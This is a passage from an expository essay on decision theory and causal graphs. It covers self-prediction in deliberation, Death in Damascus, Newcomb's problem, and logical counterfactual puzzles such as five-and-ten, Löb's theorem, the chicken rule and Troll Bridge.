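*SCOUT* (2026) learns cyclic graphs from experiments that alter mechanisms, even when the altered mechanisms are unknown, and *RECLAIM* (2026) allows for measurement error. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) chooses which variables to adjust for when estimating an effect, whether or not the graph has cycles. All three use σ-separation, and *Algorithmics for Graphical Separation Criteria* (2026) describes how to test for it by searching the graph.

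Xiang considers which predictions remain valid after an intervention elsewhere in the system. In the linear pair, suppose X stops responding to Y, so that a falls from 0.5 to 0. The slope for predicting Y from X then drops from 0.8 to 0.5, even though Y's equation hasn't changed. Xiang characterises the sets of predictors that avoid this problem, treating each strongly connected component as a unit.

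### Loops that run through beliefs

Cyclic models suit a belief that adjusts gradually to something people can measure repeatedly. One example is the person who breathes 12 + r/4 times a minute after reading a predicted rate of r. If a researcher first predicts 0 and then always announces the last measured rate, the announcements are 0, 12, 15, 15.75 and so on. Each is a quarter as far from 16 as the one before, so they approach 16, which is the model's solution. A pollster who publishes a new forecast every week may be in a similar position if voters respond only mildly.

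However, choices often change abruptly as a prediction changes. Suppose a predictor announces the probability that an agent will choose act 1. The agent chooses 1 if the announced probability is below one half, chooses 0 if it is above, and tosses a fair coin if it is exactly one half. The only solution is to announce one half. But if the predictor starts at 0 and then announces whatever the agent did last, the announcements alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The predictor can therefore use the solution only if it can work it out in advance.

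A prediction made only once has no such sequence of announcements. Any adjustment happens inside the predictor, which might try out an announcement, simulate the agent's response and revise the announcement. In that case it is better to draw the calculation step by step, with a default announcement for when time runs out, which removes the cycle.

Beliefs also make interventions ambiguous, because an agent's response to a change depends on whether the agent knows about it, as with pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A room, by contrast, heats up the same way whoever turned on the heater. Suppose X is the share of graduates that a firm hires and Y is the share of workers who get degrees. If somebody forces the firm to hire every graduate, the equation for Y predicts how workers respond only if they hear about the change.

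The modeller can fix this by giving the workers' belief about X its own node, with an arrow from whatever informs them. If an equation instead sets the belief equal to the true value of X, the model leaves out that source and can't show what happens when the workers are misinformed.

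## Deciding whether the agent may predict its own choice

An agent that uses a causal graph to choose may also have beliefs about what it will choose. These beliefs affect how it values the side bet that Newcomb's opaque box is full. The bet seems to be worth $215 to an agent that relies on past players, but −$95 once the agent takes into account that it is a two-boxer. To get the second figure, the agent needs a probability for its own act. The graph can include this probability at the decision node, or it can give the node no probability, as an influence diagram does.

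The argument for leaving the agent's probabilities for its own choice blank is known by the philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that an agent that is choosing gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis, while Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek reject it. Both sides agree that an onlooker can predict what the agent will do, and most defenders of the thesis let the agent predict what it will choose next week.

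### What a blank does to the rest of the graph

Spohn proposed in 1977 that decision models should contain no probabilities for the agent's acts. An act then has no parents in the graph, because an arrow into it would require a table giving the act's probability for each value of the parent. Anything that is not downstream of the act is therefore independent of it, so in Newcomb's problem the act gives no evidence about the prediction. Spohn's later reflexive graphs do contain probabilities for acts, but he still keeps them out of the part that determines the choice.

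A modeller could instead leave the act blank and keep the table for the prediction given the act. The blank then spreads. If an event E is more likely given act A than without it, the probability calculus implies that

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent assigns probability 0.63 to the box being full. The agent must then assign probability (0.63 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.63, to taking one box. An agent with no probability for its act therefore can't have one for the prediction either. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, extends this argument to other events. If you believe that your twin will choose as you do, you can't have a probability for the twin's choice. Or suppose your wife will worry if and only if you go on holiday to Iraq. Then you can't have a probability for her worrying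 while you are deciding where to go.

Conditional probabilities can also determine the agent's probability for its own choice. Suppose the predictor correctly foresees 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and 99% of its predictions of each kind come true. These four figures are consistent only if the agent takes one box with probability one half. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. The story gives the probability of each choice given the prediction. To work out the probability of each prediction given the choice, the agent needs a probability for the prediction, and this implies a probability for its own act.

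The side bet shows what each kind of graph gives a causal agent that takes both boxes:

| The decision node | Chance that the box is full | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, with the act independent of the prediction | 0.63, from past players | $215 |
| Blank, with the table for the prediction kept | none | undefined |
| Filled, and the agent is sure it will take both boxes | 0.01 | −$95 |

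The second graph is enough for an evidential agent, which only needs the probability of a full box given each act. A causal agent needs the unconditional probability of a full box, and only the third graph gives the correct value. With a filled node, the agent also learns about its predictor as it deliberates. The probability of a full box is 0.01 + 0.98 × P(one box), so the more the agent leans towards taking both boxes, the less likely it thinks the opaque box is to be full. Once its probability of taking one box falls below about 0.19, the bet is no longer worth making.

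### Bets on one's own act

Many decision theorists measure probabilities by bets. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket for $4.50 that pays $10 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.45. Spohn argues that no such price exists for a ticket that pays if you perform a particular act, because you control whether it pays.

Suppose act A is worth 6 to you and act B is worth 10, and somebody sells tickets that pay if you do A. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 adds 5 to the value of A, so you should buy it and do A, for a total of 11. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 adds only 2, so you should refuse it and do B. Both tickets cost two thirds of what they pay, so if your probability for A determined which tickets you bought, you would buy both or refuse both.

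Rabinowicz, who reconstructs the argument this way, objects that it assumes you are certain to do A once you have bought the first ticket. Betting on an act is different from deciding to do it, and the weak thesis itself rules out certainty about what you will choose. In the better version he suggests for Spohn, being offered a ticket makes A more likely, so the ticket can't measure how likely A was before the offer.

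This version of the argument may also rule out probabilities for your later choices, because a bet on what you will do next week also gives you a reason to do it. Rabinowicz describes a game where you can stop at once for a payoff of 9 or pass the move to a partner. The partner can end the game with nothing for you, or pass the move back and let you choose between 10 and 0. Even if your partner is sure to pass it back, you should pass only if you are at least 90% sure that you will then choose the 10. You therefore need a probability for your own later choice to justify your first move.

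One could measure an agent's probabilities for its later acts with bets that it forgets as soon as it makes them. But the agent has no time to forget a bet on the choice it is making now, so the argument does single out present choices after all. Rabinowicz accepts that these choices have no betting rate but denies that they therefore have no probability. In Hájek's example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake.

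In such cases the bet disturbs the probability it measures, but that probability existed beforehand, just as a tyre had a pressure before the gauge let some air out. Rabinowicz describes a bet that would not disturb the choice. The agent agrees to a price for a ticket that pays $10 if it does A, before learning whether it will have to buy or sell the ticket and with no idea which is more likely. If the agent judges offers by their worst case and its probability for A is 0.3, the only price it can accept is $3, since at any other price either buying or selling has an expected loss. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete uncertainty is rare, so the method has little practical use, but it shows that a probability for one's own act could be connected to betting.

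### Certainty and the list of options

Levi combines the point about bets with the weak thesis:

1. Suppose the agent prefers act a to act b, and somebody offers it a ticket that pays $10 if it does a.
2. At any price up to $10, doing a with the ticket is at least as good as doing a without it. The highest price the agent would pay is therefore the full $10.
3. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will do a.
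4. An act that the agent is certain not to do is no longer an option, so b drops out.
5. Only rational acts are left, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out.

To avoid this result, Levi gives up the probabilities.

Rabinowicz objects to the move from the second step to the third. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, the agent may want the ticket together with a, and still refuse to pay $10 for the ticket if it doubts that it will do a. Levi answers that the combination is itself an option, and that an agent that chooses it cannot doubt that it will carry it out. Someone who considers the ticket separately is no longer deliberating about a.

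Levi seems right about this, but under his answer the betting rate measures the agent's control over the act. An agent that can do a at will should pay up to $10 for the ticket, however unlikely it thought a was a minute ago. Levi writes that this rate doesn't reveal a degree of belief, and that his argument depends on treating the two as equal. He also accepts that an agent can consistently assign probabilities to its acts, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

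Hájek objects to other steps in Levi's argument. An agent can doubt its own rationality. Even if it is certain that it will choose rationally, it may not yet know which act is rational, and finding out is the purpose of deliberating. Levi may have in mind an ideal agent that sees the answer at once, but Hájek replies that such an agent doesn't deliberate. He also points out that someone who is certain they will order the red wine is still able to order the white.

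This last reply works for interventions, because setting the act to b replaces the mechanism of the decision, and the model allows this even if the agent is certain to do a. It works less well for an evidential agent, which has to condition on b and therefore needs b to have a positive probability. This gives such an agent a reason to accept the weak thesis, but not the strong one.

### Whether the probability does any work

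Spohn's remaining argument is that a model of the decision can leave out the probability of each act. The agent chooses the act it likes most, and how much it likes an act depends on what would follow from it, not on how likely the act is. This is correct for the umbrella problem, where the agent finds the best policy without estimating how often it will carry an umbrella.

Rabinowicz has three replies. First, a probability the agent doesn't use does no harm, so the agent has no reason to forget a prediction it made yesterday from good evidence. Second, the probability can save effort, since the agent needn't spend much time on an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose. Third, the agent's expectations about its act can shift as it deliberates, and this can change which act looks best. Spohn responded that the second and third replies treat decision theory as a theory of how people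 deliberate, and he considers it entirely inadequate for that purpose.

Spohn's response doesn't apply to the side bet, because there the probability enters the expected utility. Hájek points out more generally that if a causal agent's acts are correlated with the relevant states of the world, it needs probabilities for the acts to get probabilities for the states. Spohn's argument therefore holds when nothing relevant is correlated with the act, or when the same act is best in every state, as in Newcomb's problem without the bet.

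Another exception is an agent that can't tell which instance it is. If the two instances that have to press matching keys are unnumbered, each has to estimate what the other will press. But both have the same beliefs and follow the same procedure, so each one's estimate also applies to its own choice. Rabinowicz notes the same difficulty for absentminded agents.

### A gap while the agent makes up its mind

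Hájek discusses a different reason for the blank, given by Huw Price, which is that from the agent's own point of view there is no evidence about how it will choose. Hájek replies that the agent has more evidence than anybody else, because it knows how it chose before and can notice a slight inclination that no onlooker can detect. He follows Joyce, who holds that an agent's will generates its own evidence and overrides what others could infer from its past.

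Hájek adds that on the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities would vanish when it begins to deliberate and reappear when it has decided, without any new evidence. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) replies with the example of Miss Marple, who was 75% confident at breakfast that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something relevant, and she is still working out what it implies. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and nobody yet knows where it will settle. Such gaps occur whenever updating takes time, and Liu and Price regard deliberation as updating about what one will do. This also explains why the person with the most information may be the one without a settled probability.

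One could say instead that Marple keeps the 75% figure and marks it as out of date. Liu and Price accept this and conclude that the dispute is partly about what to call a credence. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that Joyce's rejection of the thesis rests on similar choices of words, and that he largely agrees with its defenders.

Liu and Price think the thesis still has a valid core, which they call transparency. Roughly, you find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true, without observing yourself. In the same way, you settle what you will do by considering what to do. They compare this to a tennis challenge, where a spectator can guess what the line-calling system will decide, but the guess plays no part in the umpiring because the system's ruling will override it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) likewise argues that predictions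 and decisions both give you a view of your future, but that a decision rests on reasons for acting instead of evidence.

For someone drawing a graph, the marked figure is the useful suggestion, because it lets the node hold a provisional number until the agent's decision replaces it. It is still disputed whether the agent may use this number in its calculations before deciding. Price has suggested that the number should not guide the choice, but in the next problem it does.

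In *Deliberation and Prediction*, Vavova (2016) thinks Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. She states it as a claim about whether it is rational to consider evidence about one's likely acts. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no case for a blanket ban on considering such evidence. But it maintains that what an ideally rational and strong-willed person would do still matters, even for someone who expects to fall short.

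### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this problem in 1978. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting in the city he predicted, so you want to be in the other one. If you expect to go to Aleppo, Death is probably there, so Damascus looks better. But if you then expect to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks better.

Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process in which the agent's expectations about its own choice change step by step. As Hájek describes it, the agent starts undecided, with a probability for each act. It computes the expected utility of each act, raises the probability of every act that is better than its present mixture of acts, and repeats.

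Let p be your probability of going to Aleppo. Suppose Death is right 90% of the time, and surviving is worth 1 and dying 0. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so for a causal agent

U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p and U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A simple updating rule that fits Skyrms's description is

new p = p + k × [U(Aleppo) − U(Damascus)],

where k determines how far the agent moves at each step. With k = 0.25 and a strong initial leaning towards Aleppo, the first steps are:

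| Step | p | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.308 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.431 | 0.569 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.459 | 0.541 |

Each step covers 40% of the remaining distance to one half, the only value at which the two cities look equally good. An agent that moved five times as far at each step would alternate forever between 0.9 and 0.1, like the predictor that keeps announcing whatever the agent did last.

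Joyce requires an agent to use all the information that deliberation can provide before it acts. An agent that left for Damascus at step 0 would ignore the evidence from its own change of mind about where Death is. Brad Armendt allows the agent to stop earlier if further thinking would take too much time or effort. Frank Arntzenius calls the resting point a mixed decision, meaning that the agent ends deliberation with these probabilities for its acts.

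At the resting point, each city has an expected utility of 0.5, but Death still finds nine travellers out of ten. The expected utility leaves out the evidence that the act will provide. If you set out for Aleppo and notice that you are doing so, p rises towards 1 and you want to turn back. An evidential agent values each city at 0.1 throughout and has no reason to change its probabilities. Either agent could raise its chance of survival to one half by tossing a coin that Death can't foresee.

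If the journey to Aleppo lowers utility by 0.4, the expected utility of going there falls to 0.5 − 0.8p, and the resting point moves to p = 0.25, where both cities have an expected utility of 0.3. Starting again from 0.9, p moves to 0.64, 0.48, 0.39 and 0.33. If the journey lowers utility by 0.8 or more, p falls to 0 and the agent stays in Damascus.

If Death is still right 90% of the time both about people who stay in Damascus and about people who go to Aleppo, those who stay average 0.1 and those who go average −0.3. An agent that goes with probability 0.25 therefore averages 0, and would do better to stay in Damascus. Filling the node gives the causal agent consistent beliefs here, but doesn't answer the objection that causal agents end up poorer.

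The feedback can also reinforce a choice. Suppose a benefactor who is right 90% of the time leaves a prize in the city where he expects you to go. Then the more likely you think you are to go to a city, the better it looks. A probability of one half is still an equilibrium, but any departure from it grows until you are certain where you will go. If you start with a 0.6 probability of going to Aleppo, you end up there, and if you start with 0.4, you end up in Damascus. An agent that conforms to announced predictions likewise has two consistent outcomes.

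### Whether deliberation removes the correlation in Newcomb's problem

For a causal agent deliberating about Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever it expects, so its probability of taking both rises to 1. For an evidential agent, the result depends on what it learns about itself as it deliberates.

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey thought an evidential agent would take both boxes too. Their argument is a general form of the tickle defence that replaces a craving with the beliefs and desires the agent knows it has by the end of deliberation.

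Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines the argument as a process. Let δ be the chance of a full box given one-boxing minus the chance given two-boxing. The expected values differ by

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × δ − $1,000,

so one-boxing looks better as long as δ is above 0.001. If δ stays at 0.8 throughout, the agent becomes certain that it will take one box.

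Skyrms assumed instead that δ shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. For example, let δ = 3.2 × p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of taking both boxes. An undecided agent starts with δ = 0.8, so one-boxing looks better and p falls, but δ falls with it. At p ≈ 0.0003, δ reaches 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If p fell further, taking both boxes would look better and p would rise again, so the agent stays there, almost sure that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts out more than 99.9% sure of taking both boxes becomes certain that it will take both.

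Huttegger objects that Skyrms's agent stops thinking while its act is still evidence about the box. In his own model, δ is a separate quantity that keeps shrinking as long as the agent examines its attitudes, whatever the value of p. Suppose δ starts at 0.8 and halves at every step. After nine steps it is about 0.0016, and the agent still leans towards one box. After ten it is about 0.0008, so p starts to rise, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both boxes.

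Huttegger's result depends on how much of the correlation introspection can remove. With these sums of money, even removing 99% would leave δ at 0.008, eight times too high. He accepts that the process can fail if the predictor knows something the agent can't discover about how it makes decisions. He says such an agent doesn't regard its choice as based purely on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses.

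A predictor that runs an exact copy of the agent raises a further difficulty. The copy introspects in the same way and reaches the same conclusion, so the conclusion remains evidence about the box until the agent has reached it. An agent that knows this has no obvious reason to let δ shrink while it is still deliberating, even if its choice depends only on its beliefs, desires and decision rule.

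## Checking for conclusions that make themselves true

Most agents still have some doubt about what they will choose after introspection, but a computer program that can read its own code may be able to work it out exactly. If the program is an evidential agent and concludes that it will not take act A, then P(A) = 0, and conditioning on A gives 0/0 instead of an expected utility. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. A deterministic agent that knows its code and its inputs therefore already knows its act.

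An undefined value is at least easy to notice. A definite but false verdict about an act is worse if it leads the agent to reject the act, because the agent then never finds out that the verdict was false. Researchers call such a verdict a spurious counterfactual.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

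```
A():
  search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form
     "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
     where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
  if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
  otherwise return 10

U():
  if A() = 10, return 10
  if A() = 5, return 5
```

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The arrow is the "if" of logic, so "p → q" is true whenever p is false. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. This is surprising because $5 is not better than $10, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10 by default.

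The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Then

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □P → P, meaning that P is true if the system can prove it, then it can prove P. The system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though this formula only expresses trust in its own proofs. If P is a contradiction, □P → P means that the system is consistent, so the theorem implies Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

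The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, the system can check the proof, so "L is provable" is itself provable.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, then P is provable, and so P is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3, "if L is provable, then P", is equivalent to L, so we have proved L.
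5. Since L is provable, P follows by step 3.

*New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the theorem as illustrating the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose P is provable.
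2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x > y.
3. The agent returns 5.
4. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. "A() = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. P is therefore true. The argument so far uses only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out, which means that it can prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

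Every step is valid and P is true, but the agent misuses P. The second half of P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, but the agent treats it as information about what would happen if it did. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find the proof.

### Steps that depend on the program's details

Step 3 depends on which act is the default. Suppose the program returned 10 if it found a proof that the $10 was better, and 5 otherwise. The same argument with the numbers changed would then prove that taking the $5 leaves the agent with nothing. The agent would therefore take the $10, which is the right choice, but for an equally bad reason.

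Step 2 infers "the agent finds the proof" from "a proof exists". For the program above, this only requires a long enough search, because every proof with x > y leads to the same act. But many agents would search for the payoff of each act separately and stop at the first one they can prove. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that the argument then works only if the agent knows the order of its search. If it worked regardless of the order, the agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

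Benson-Tilsen studies an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) and has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given sentence is provable. For each act, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order. He proves that its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on the payoff it tests first for each act. If the agent is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine combinations of first tests. If ties go to the $10, the agent takes the $5 in two of the nine. In both, the first payoff it tests is 0 for the $10 bill and either 5 or 10 for the $5 bill.

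One could instead let the agent trust the shortest proof. This works in the five-and-ten problem because the agent can read the true payoffs directly from the universe's code. But Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long computation to the universe before it pays out the $10. A proof of the true payoff has to follow that computation to its end, while the spurious proof doesn't need to examine that branch and stays about as short as before. If the branch ended in $0 instead of $10, the same spurious proof could lead the agent to take the $5, which would then be the correct choice.

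Slepnev's post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for such agents. In the post's main example, an agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. Löb's theorem lets the other program supply a valid proof that makes the agent choose a payoff of 5 over one of 10, so checking arguments for validity is not enough to make the agent safe.

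### Doubt about the hardware

An agent may know its code perfectly but can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. Every act then has at least a small positive probability, so the expected value given an act is never 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the value can be defined and still be unreasonable. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can also repeat the whole Löbian argument within that 95%.

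Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. To put numbers on this, suppose the left path leads to $5 and the right path to $10. With a probability of one in a million, a ray makes the agent take the path it didn't plan to take, and the damage later costs it $100. If the agent plans to go left, it goes right only when damaged, so

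E(U | right) = 10 − 100 = −90 and E(U | left) = 5.

The agent keeps going left. If it had planned to go right, the values would be 10 for right and 5 − 100 = −95 for left, and it would keep going right. Both habits are self-confirming, and the agent can't tell from the conditional probabilities that it has the worse one. Under do(right), damage is as unlikely as before, and the right path is worth almost exactly $10 whatever the agent's habit. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that conditions on the unusual act would pay a significant sum to be reset, since the act is evidence of damage.

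### Forced exploration

A learning agent can base its estimates on experience instead of proofs, but it gets no experience of acts it never takes. Suppose it draws its estimates from a market where traders bet on the result of each act. A bet on the result of taking the $10 is void unless the agent takes the $10. A rich trader can bet forever that taking the $10 yields nothing. The agent believes the market price and takes the $5, so the bet is void and the trader never loses money.

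Epsilon-exploration prevents this by making the agent take every act with some small probability ε, whatever its estimates. The trader then loses money whenever the agent explores. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing from it about ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

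If similar situations recur often enough, such an agent can eventually learn realistic estimates, provided that its hypotheses include the true environment. But some acts are too dangerous to try even once. Exploration also shows what happens when the agent takes an act unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes the act out of habit.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that results from random exploration, or may forgive it as a one-off. The applicant therefore learns that stealing is profitable, although someone who stole habitually wouldn't get the job.

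The loss can be large. Suppose an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and also receives $100 times the probability it had assigned beforehand to taking the $5. For any fixed probability, taking the $10 earns $5 more, and exploration confirms this every time. The agent therefore settles on the $10 and earns little more than $10 per round, whereas an agent that reliably took the $5 would earn about $105.

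Exploration, like a randomised trial of acts, estimates the effect of do(act). It misses whatever responds to the agent's rule, so it gives the wrong data to anyone who wants the agent to earn the $105.

### Playing chicken with the universe

In April 2011, Vladimir Nesov formulated a rule that makes an agent's own act unprovable: if you can prove that you won't take some act, take it immediately. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives a proof that uses this rule, under the name "play chicken with the universe". The universe is a program for Newcomb's problem that runs A() twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to get the agent's choice. The agent has an oracle for provability and does the following:

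1. If "A() ≠ a" is provable for some act a, return a.
2. Otherwise, find for each act a a payoff u such that "A() = a → U() = u" is provable.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff.

The universe's code is enough to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose it were also provable that one-boxing yields $42. The two payoffs for one-boxing contradict each other, so it would be provable that the agent doesn't one-box. Step 1 would then make the agent one-box, and the system would have proved something false. This can't happen if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes one box. This result is a theorem, and the rule in step 1 never triggers.

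Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of his type, only a search order that starts with the highest possible payoff for every act guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs are. Searching in this order amounts to playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it won't take some act, it would credit that act with the highest payoff and then take it.

A wiki entry called *5-and-10* describes the opposite worry. An algorithm proves that it will never take the $5, derives from this that taking the $5 leads to any payoff one likes, and takes the $5 to get that payoff. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this can't happen to an agent that tests outcomes from best to worst using a consistent system, because the agent would be taking an act it had proved it wouldn't take. The same method can still fail when it judges other programs. If a program always returns "Low", one can prove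 that it never returns "Med", so the method may recommend "Med" as the program's best option even though "High" pays more.

No real computer has an oracle for provability, but a computable agent can search for an honest proof about each act and, alongside it, for a proof that it won't take the act. If the system is consistent, no proof of the second kind can be as short as the honest one. But Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying even with an oracle, because the agent sabotages its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. The closest equivalent is to take any act whose probability is zero, but in one framework this may guarantee the act only an infinitesimal probability.

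*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a contradiction can arise even if the agent has proved nothing directly about its act. Suppose an agent always pictures the number on the bill it is about to take, and a brain scan lets it prove that it will picture a 5. It can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will picture a 10. Assuming that it takes the $10 therefore leads to a contradiction, from which the agent can prove any payoff for taking it.

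This objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If taking the $10 leads to a contradiction, it is provable that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the rule applies. An agent with a limited search is less safe, because it might find the false payoff before the proof that it doesn't take the $10.

### A safe bridge that the agent won't cross

A more serious objection comes from Sam Eisenstat, whose results Abram Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* has a simple version. Crossing is worth 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and staying is worth 5. The agent crosses if crossing provably leads to 10, and stays otherwise.

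1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. Then there is a proof that crossing leads to 10.
3. Arithmetic can check this proof, so it is also provable that the agent crosses.
4. Together, these make it provable that the agent gets 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
6. The agent therefore gets 0.

This argument is itself a proof in arithmetic that crossing leads to 0, so the agent stays, even though arithmetic is consistent and a program that just returned "cross" would have earned 10. The proof is short, so preferring short proofs doesn't help. Adding the chicken rule doesn't help either, because it only makes the agent also cross if it proves that it won't, and crossing for that reason would again mean that arithmetic is inconsistent.

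An agent whose axioms also include the consistency of Peano arithmetic can prove that this bridge is safe. But if the troll tests the consistency of this stronger system instead, the same argument applies.

*Troll Bridge* concedes that staying is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would have blown up, which is strange. One might expect an agent that weighs probabilities to do better. Suppose it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying, and otherwise takes the act with the higher expected utility, staying if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing. A safe crossing is worth 10, staying 0 and an explosion −10.

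Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It values crossing at −10 and staying at 0, so only the first clause can have made it cross, and the bridge blows up. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10, and by Löb's theorem this is provable. The agent therefore stays. It would stay even if the explosion lost it only 0.000001, because it is certain of the explosion and never weighs a small risk against a gain of 10.

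In this version, the dumb reason for crossing is the chicken rule. It could instead be random exploration, since a troll could also punish crossings that happen by chance. According to the post, an exploring agent that learns from experience can cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. The post doesn't include the derivation for that case.

One reader replied that the agent's reasoning is sane: if I cross, I must have proved my own consistency, so I must be inconsistent, so I had better not cross. The answer compared the agent to a chess player. A player who starts from "I would have to be mad to make this move" can reject a good move merely because they reject it, so the player has to work out a move's consequences before judging whether it is mad. The post allows that the problem may be too hard for any agent. The troll is contrived, but the example still refutes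 the idea that the chicken rule always gives an agent sensible expectations about acts it doesn't take.

### Replacing the logical "if"

The proofs above all use the logical "if". According to a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the five-and-ten problem arises only because people replaced the counterfactual "if" with the logical one to reuse existing proof systems. "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true, but "if the agent took the $10, it would get nothing" is false.

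It is hard to say what the second sentence means when its first half is logically impossible. According to the standard view in philosophy, all such sentences are true. Jenny (2018) argues against this view in *Counterpossibles in Science*, using examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide which formulas of logic are valid. Mathematicians accept that if one could, there would also be an algorithm for deciding which programs halt, but they can show that it wouldn't follow that there was one for deciding all truths of arithmetic. They can do this by replacing the impossible supposition with a clear one, that a computer has an oracle for validity, and working out what else it could compute. To do the same for an agent's output, one would first have to specify which other computations change along with it.

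Benson-Tilsen mentions a simple replacement, in which the agent asks what the universe would pay any program that returns 10, rather than what follows if its own program returns 10. This gives the correct payoffs for both bills, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. The do-operator also gives the correct payoffs, with do(A = 10) leading to $10. It never divides by the act's probability, so 0/0 can't arise.

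The modeller needs a node that can be cut free from the rest of the graph. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, A() runs in two places, so the modeller first has to choose between setting one act and setting the output of the computation. The proof-searching agent doesn't need to know where its copies are, because any valid proof about the universe takes them into account, even if the code is scrambled. The agent reasons about its own program as part of the universe, which lets it account for its copies but also exposes it to spurious proofs.

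Soares and Fallenstein also point out that an accurate description of a machine includes its transistors but has no single node for its act. A modeller can add that node by ignoring the details, but may then miss side effects, such as an act overheating the machine because it requires more computation than another.

### Whether any answer is correct

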